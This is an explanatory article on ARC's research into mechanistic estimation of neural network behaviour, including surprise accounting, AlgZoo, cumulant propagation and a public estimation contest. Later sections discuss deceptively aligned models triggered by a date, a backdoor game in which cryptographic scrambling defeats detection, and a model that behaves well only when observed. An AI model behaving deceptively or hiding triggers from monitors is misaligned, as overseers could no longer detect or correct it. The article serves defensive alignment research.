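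The next step uses the fact that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws (NOT of "A and B" is "not A or not B"), the bottom half is therefore the negation of the top. Anything OR its own negation is TRUE, so no surprise is left about the output. The seven gate pairs add seven bits, bringing the total to 23.

Hilton knew not to expect a better explanation of this circuit, because he had made it himself. He drew the top half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the halves with an OR. A random circuit would match this pattern about once in $2^{23}$, or 8.4 million, tries. When the total surprise equals the amount of selection that went into making something, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The final explanation is also a proof, but the method doesn't require one. For a circuit that scrambles its inputs like a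 cryptographic hash function, Hilton would not expect to do better than treating the output as random.

One reader asked where the fact to be explained would come from in practice, since nobody can check every input of a real model. Hilton suggested sampling. Developers could look for the best explanation of why a model misbehaves less than once in a million tries, then use it to estimate how likely misbehaviour is. He thought the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one if all anyone knew about the circuit was that it outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time, and that explanation shows that the circuit outputs TRUE on the remaining inputs too.

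A more serious objection was that the bit counts are arbitrary, and Hilton conceded this. Noticing an OR gate counts as one bit only because he assumed a "reference class" of circuits in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire has a NOT half the time. With four equally likely kinds of gate, each of the eight gate checks would take two bits and the same explanation would total 31 bits. He called this arbitrariness an obstacle to making the method formal, and said that a paper then in preparation would explore it but not resolve it. It hardly matters for the toy circuit, because he knew how he had drawn it, but it matters more for a trained network, where the choice of class affects whether an explanation counts as complete.

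Another reader thought surprise accounting sounded like minimum description length, the established principle of choosing the model that gives the shortest description of the data. Hilton agreed that the motivation is the same but said that the two solve different problems. Given 256 inputs that all lead to TRUE, someone applying minimum description length would choose a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Someone using surprise accounting has to explain why the complicated circuit at hand behaves as it does. This is the relevant problem for alignment, because the danger would lie in the network that developers actually trained.

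### AlgZoo

Nobody knows whether people or programs can find explanations like this for trained networks. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) called it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. ARC's second bet is that explaining a network is not much harder than training it, and he put the chance of that at "less than 50-50".

In January 2026 Hilton published a very small-scale test of the idea. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Explaining one of these networks means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, which is deduced from the weights without generalising from sampled outputs. ARC grades the estimates by surprise accounting and, increasingly, by whether they are as accurate as random sampling for the same compute. It conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always match sampling in this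 way, given suitable advice.

The networks ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent, meaning that they read one number at a time and keep a running memory of $d$ values, called hidden neurons. For a sequence $x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}$, the memory starts at $h_0=0$ and follows

$$h_t=\max\left(0,\;W^{hi}x_{t-1}+W^{hh}h_{t-1}\right),\qquad \text{scores}=W^{oh}h_n,$$

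where the maximum turns each negative value into zero. There is one score for each of the $n$ positions, and the highest one is the network's answer. The three matrices contain $d+d^2+nd$ parameters in all. The test inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

With two neurons and two numbers there are 10 parameters, and the task is to say which number is smaller. ARC's analysis of the trained network led to a perfect one that is easy to follow:

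$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&+1\\+1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix}.$$

After the network reads the first number, $x_0$, its memory holds $\max(x_0,0)$ and $\max(-x_0,0)$. After it reads the second, $x_1$, its memory holds $\max(x_1-x_0,0)$ and $\max(x_0-x_1,0)$. The first position then scores $x_1-x_0$ and the second scores $x_0-x_1$, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

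The trained network has the same pattern of signs, once its neurons have been rescaled in a way that doesn't affect the output, but its weights are not so neat. Let $\Delta$ be the second position's score minus the first's, which should be positive exactly when $x_0>x_1$. If each pair of inputs is a point in the plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge

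$$\Delta=a_0x_0-a_1x_1$$

for some positive $a_0$ and $a_1$. Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the diagonal $x_0=x_1$, and there it is enough to check which coefficient is larger. The other two contain the diagonal, so the network is right throughout them only if $a_0=a_1$. Training made the coefficients equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048.

The line where the network changes its answer is off the diagonal by about $1/2^{12}$ of a radian. Pairs of normal draws are equally likely to point in any direction, so the network is wrong in two wedges of that angle out of a full circle of $2\pi$, or about one time in $2\pi\times2^{11}\approx13{,}000$. The measured rate is very close to this. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

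The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten weights and for whether each of the four entries of $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

The calculation is essentially exact, so almost nothing is left over. ARC considers this a full understanding, since training plausibly had to do about 40 bits of selection to make the coefficients match so closely. The middle item looks like double counting, because only one neuron is active at the end in each outer wedge, and the ratio $a_0/a_1$ is then just the size of one entry of $W^{hh}$, which the first item already counts. A total of 36 would fit the conclusion equally well, since nobody knows exactly how much selection the training did.

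Checking wedges one at a time becomes impractical for longer sequences, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with sequence length and the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. For the next network, which has four neurons and 32 parameters and takes sequences of three numbers, ARC had to exploit approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The network is right 98.5% of the time. Hilton wrote two estimates of that figure, which use different amounts of compute and roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network, but is less confident than it was about the smaller one. The analysis again led to a better network, built by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

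The next network that ARC has worked on seriously has sixteen neurons and 432 parameters, and takes ten numbers as input. It gives the right answer 95.3% of the time, but ARC does not understand how it works.

Researchers did find out what some of its neurons do. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it, so their sum is always the current maximum. If the sequence begins 3, 1, 5, then neuron 2 goes 0, 3, 3 and neuron 4 goes 3, 0, 2. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the current maximum and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar gaps, but neuron 6 leaves the second most recent number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest takes its place, so these features are useful for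 the task. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums, and it is 99% accurate.

None of this yields the 95.3% figure. The five neurons are the easy ones, and nobody has worked out the dense connections of most of the other eleven. ARC can't match most of the trained network's sixteen neurons to the 22 in the handmade network. Each description is also approximate, and nobody has tracked the errors, which grow as the neurons get more complex. To predict how often the network fails, one would have to know how large those errors are and when they change the answer.

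ARC therefore challenged the public to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as random sampling does with the same compute. Sampling is hard to match, because running the network on a thousand random sequences takes about three million multiplications and typically gives the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. To exclude lucky guesses, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging a method's squared error over many altered copies of the network.

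Two readers took up the challenge in the comments. One found that four of the neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in their activity, though closer to 95% in some cases. This reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce the pattern and had not looked at most of the other neurons.

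The other, Martin Keane, got further. He set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. He also found that the network stores the answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. The reply was a request for a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. Keane said he was getting close, and later posted code that works out which neurons are active at each step and reduces the rest of the computation to a single matrix for each placement of the two largest numbers. He wasn't sure he had followed the brief. His matrices describe how the network handles the two largest numbers, but an accuracy estimate also has to account for interference from the others. Nobody in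 the discussion produced such an estimate.

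## Outperforming random sampling, and what ARC wants from it

Random sampling is a good way to measure how often a network makes ordinary mistakes, but it is much worse at finding very rare failures, including those of a deceptively aligned model. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton gave the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Samples from ordinary use before then would look fine, but the failure would become common once the date arrived. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024), Hilton and Mark Xu compared deceptive alignment to a backdoor that comes from ordinary training instead of an attacker.

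Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes two ways heuristic explanations could help. One is low probability estimation, or working out how likely a model is to do something too rare to turn up in samples. The other is mechanistic anomaly detection, or noticing when an output looks good for a different reason than it did in training. For example, a camera might show a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there, or because an AI has tampered with the camera.

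In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried low probability estimation on small language models with one to four layers. Their method inspired by heuristic explanations fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates it to rare outputs. It beat plain sampling, but not methods that search for inputs that cause the rare output and then correct for having searched. This was disappointing for ARC's approach, though searching fails in some theoretical cases, such as when a model misbehaves only when given a password and stores that password only in scrambled form.

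### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around outperforming sampling, for reasons Eric Neyman explained in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose a developer builds a detector that reads a model's outputs and flags catastrophic ones. The developer could look for inputs that set off the detector and train the model not to produce the flagged outputs. A model smarter than the detector might fool it, which ARC treats as a separate problem. But even with a perfect detector, the developer has to know how often it goes off, and if catastrophes are rare enough, no sample will contain one.

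Suppose the detector goes off only when three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $(10^{-6})^3=10^{-18}$. It would take about $10^{18}$ random samples to see one catastrophe, but roughly estimating the probability of each condition separately takes only about a million samples, or three million in all.

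The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, measuring each one separately would give the same results, but the true probability of all three would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. This is why ARC wants explanations of how a network's parts are related. An algorithm has to be able to use these explanations, but ARC doesn't expect people to understand them, so they could be as large as the network and just as hard to read.

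The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture about what such an algorithm can do. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, given a context $c$ and a random input $x$. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and every $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most proportional to that of $\theta$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

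- $\mathbb{G}$ takes at most about as long as running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples.
- On average over contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of averaging those samples:
$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$
- $\mathbb{G}$ is mechanistic.

The context is there to prevent cheating. If there were only one question, $\pi$ could just contain the answer. But $\pi$ is too short to list the answers for every possible context, so it has to contain more general information about the network.

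ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture isn't fully formal either. The idea is that an estimate should never rely on unseen behaviour resembling the behaviour already seen. Suppose a network takes $n$-bit inputs, a simple argument suggests its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs somebody tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because nothing in the explanation connects those hundred inputs to the rest. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator can't give the right answer without it. This seems perverse when the network behaves the same on every input, but the caution is appropriate for a network that behaves well only when observed.

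ARC aims only to match random sampling in general, because some features of a network are effectively random. For example, a circuit might have a hundred input bits, of which only the first ten matter, and its outputs on the 1,024 settings of those ten bits might be like coin tosses. An explanation can identify which bits matter, but the estimator still has to check the settings. If it has time to check 512, it can use those outputs and treat each of the rest as equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its expected squared error is then a quarter of what 512 random samples would give, which is a modest improvement. ARC expects much larger gains on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

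Explanations must be findable to be useful, so ARC has a second version of the conjecture, called "train and explain", in which an algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using compute at most proportional to that used for training. If explaining cost as much as training, a model would cost a developer twice as much, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

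### Cumulant propagation

ARC's clearest success so far is with multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a function that sets negative values to zero. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), Hilton presented joint work with Christiano and four others on estimating the average output of one such network over independent standard normal inputs. The network's weights are chosen at random, and the algorithm can read them.

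The method, cumulant propagation, goes back to the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. Cumulants are statistics that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders describe more complicated relationships. In a normal distribution, everything above the second order is zero. The algorithm works through the network one layer at a time, without running it on any input:

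1. Every input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all other cumulants are zero.
2. The first matrix turns the inputs into weighted sums $z_i=\sum_k W_{ik}x_k$. These are exactly normal, with covariances $\kappa(z_i,z_j)=\sum_k W_{ik}W_{jk}$. In a network of width $n$, ARC draws weights with variance $2/n$, so each $z_i$ has a variance of about 2.
3. The network replaces each $z_i$ with $\max(z_i,0)$. If $z_i$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.56 here. The new covariances also have to be worked out.
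4. The next matrix forms weighted sums of these values. In a wide network, the sums are close to normal but not exactly so, and the cumulants of third order and above describe the difference. The algorithm keeps the lowest orders and uses them to correct its estimates for the next layer.
5. After the last layer, the estimated mean is the answer.

More accuracy requires tracking higher-order cumulants. In ARC's 2025 sketch of the algorithm, the highest order it tracks is the largest $d$ for which $n^d<1/\varepsilon^2$. At a width of 256, the algorithm would start to track covariances when competing with more than 65,536 samples, and third-order cumulants at about 17 million.

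Running a network of fixed depth once takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, so sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. ARC proved that its best algorithm gets a comparable error in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$ as the network widens. The algorithm therefore beats sampling at any given depth once the network is wide enough. The theorem doesn't give the required width, so ARC also tested the algorithms on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. The best of them beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations.

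The advantage was even larger for rare events. Sampling $N$ inputs gives almost no information about probabilities far below $1/N$. With similar compute, ARC's algorithm was sometimes within 30% of the right answer for probabilities a hundred times lower than $1/N$. The compute for a million samples would then be enough to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-hundred-million event, which is close to what low probability estimation needs.

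These results have serious limits. The algorithm's performance worsens faster with depth than sampling's does, and nobody has matched sampling when depth grows in proportion to width. The algorithm often takes longer than sampling even when it uses fewer operations, because ARC hasn't seriously optimised it for hardware. Most importantly, it works only for networks with random weights, which have no learned behaviour that could be hidden.

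### From random networks to trained ones

Hilton compared ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so random networks are part of the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training.

Cumulant propagation can't do this on its own. It relies on the lowest-order departures from a normal distribution mattering most, but training can make particular higher-order ones matter much more. ARC would give the algorithm advice about which departures to track, and update it as the weights change. The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. Hilton doesn't think this works exactly as stated, because a network might first put its weights through a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An efficient description of the function's output could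 then be more useful than a description of the weights.

Before the 2026 paper, ARC had worked on a network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. It found a way to supply the necessary information as advice, but in 2025 it was still looking for a fast enough way to turn that advice into an estimate.

If the inductive step worked, developers could use the estimates for training as well as testing. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on sampled examples, whereas mechanistic training would reduce an estimate, deduced from the network, of the average loss. Suppose a disaster occurs on one input in a billion and has a loss of a billion. It adds 1 to the average loss, but a training run with a hundred million examples has about a 90% chance of never encountering it. A good mechanistic estimate could still include it, provided the input distribution gives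 the dangerous case some probability. For example, if the distribution rules out the year 2032, no estimate of average loss will count what the model does in that year.

ARC has shown on a small scale that this kind of training is possible. Its researchers trained one network to imitate another of a different width by minimising a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. The method did not outperform ordinary training. Hilton argued that even matching ordinary training's efficiency would be valuable, because mechanistic estimation and sampling produce different kinds of errors, and the resulting models would generalise differently. Nobody has yet shown that they would generalise more safely.

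### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. Contestants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling altogether. The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers and a width of 256. The next round used 32 layers at the same width, and the total prize pool rose to more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). In both rounds the compute budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs.

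The 32-layer round gave ARC's expectation little support. One contestant, who left most of the research to AI models, reported that the best purely analytic estimate had about 17 times the squared error of a sampling-based approach. This is only one contestant's experience, but it fits ARC's statement that its methods break down as depth grows. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), posted on the contest forum, recorded that two entries at the top of the leaderboard had errors lower than any published technique could explain, and that both disappeared after a rescore.

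The final round used networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, which should suit ARC's methods better. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), four weeks later than first planned. In November, ARC's blog had no post about the results, so it is not yet clear whether a mechanistic method won. The separate prize for the best algorithmic idea won't settle the question, because ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods.

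### Structure and obfuscation

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) said that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate. He thought good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He was speaking for himself, but Hilton's work on small trained networks supports his assessment, since ARC still can't explain the one with 432 parameters.

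Mechanistic anomaly detection is less developed than low probability estimation, the other application in Hilton's 2024 diagram. Winer wrote that nobody had turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that he couldn't begin to say how it would work. ARC has mostly set it aside while trying to understand why models get a low loss at all.

Even a good theory of structure might fail on a network whose structure is hidden. Hilton and Xu studied a version of this problem as a game. An attacker picks a normal function, a trigger input is drawn at random, and the attacker then makes an altered function that behaves differently on the trigger but almost identically elsewhere. The defender gets either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

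With unlimited compute, the defender can win if the two functions disagree rarely enough. For neural networks, this means on a share of inputs much smaller than one over roughly the number of parameters. The defender trains several new functions to imitate the one it received, takes their vote on the input, and checks whether the result differs from the received function's output. But if the defender has to work in a realistic amount of time, under certain cryptographic assumptions the attacker can scramble the altered function so well that the defender does barely better than guessing.

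Hilton and Xu did not think either result carried over directly to deceptive alignment. A deceptive model would reason carefully about when to misbehave, so its trigger wouldn't be random. Training new models to imitate it might also produce deception again. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, but trained networks are already hard enough to read that the problem is worth taking seriously.

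They suggested watching the training. In the game, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two functions apart, and a developer can similarly record everything that went into making a network. Winer also thinks this is necessary for estimates that stay reliable against a deceptive model. It would mean building the explanation from the start of training, so an outside auditor who received only the finished weights couldn't use this approach. It also brings back the problem of the inductive step, since a full record of training is useful only to someone who can tell which changes matter.

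### Matolcsi's objections and the odds

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and came to doubt that its agenda could succeed. His biggest worry, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), was about facts that a network picks up from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, with no deeper reason inside the network. Any explanation has to assume some facts like this, but if it can also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, it explains nothing about deception.

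Matolcsi also asked how to direct a search for explanations towards what matters. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search that favours deeper explanations could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to deception. Hilton had already listed both problems as open in 2024. In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, an ARC researcher conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the first, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

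Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026. In his view, every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, so only facts about the outside data need to be assumed. ARC would look for the simplest such facts that account for the network's performance. For example, it is a simple fact about text that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not turn it up. Christiano also no longer thinks that ARC has to choose which behaviours to explain. A single explanation, roughly as large as the network, should cover all of its learned structure, and the estimator would handle the unstructured details by using more compute.

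This position is clearer and more demanding than the one Matolcsi criticised. It also differs from what Hilton wrote in 2024, when he thought it would probably be too hard to explain every aspect of a model's behaviour well and suggested concentrating on potential catastrophes. He gave the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess as an example of a regularity that might have no further explanation, whereas Christiano now expects to be able to predict mechanistically how much losing a queen hurts a model's chances. It isn't clear whether Hilton has changed his mind. Christiano's answer on real-world data is untested, since ARC wants to explain networks in purely computational settings first.

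Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. These goals include finding explanations for trained models automatically and using those explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. Matolcsi recalled that people at ARC usually said 10 to 20%. His own figure was much lower, though he saw a decent chance that the work would produce some useful technique. Hilton doesn't seem to have published an estimate. Christiano thought that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He also thought that if the approach was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
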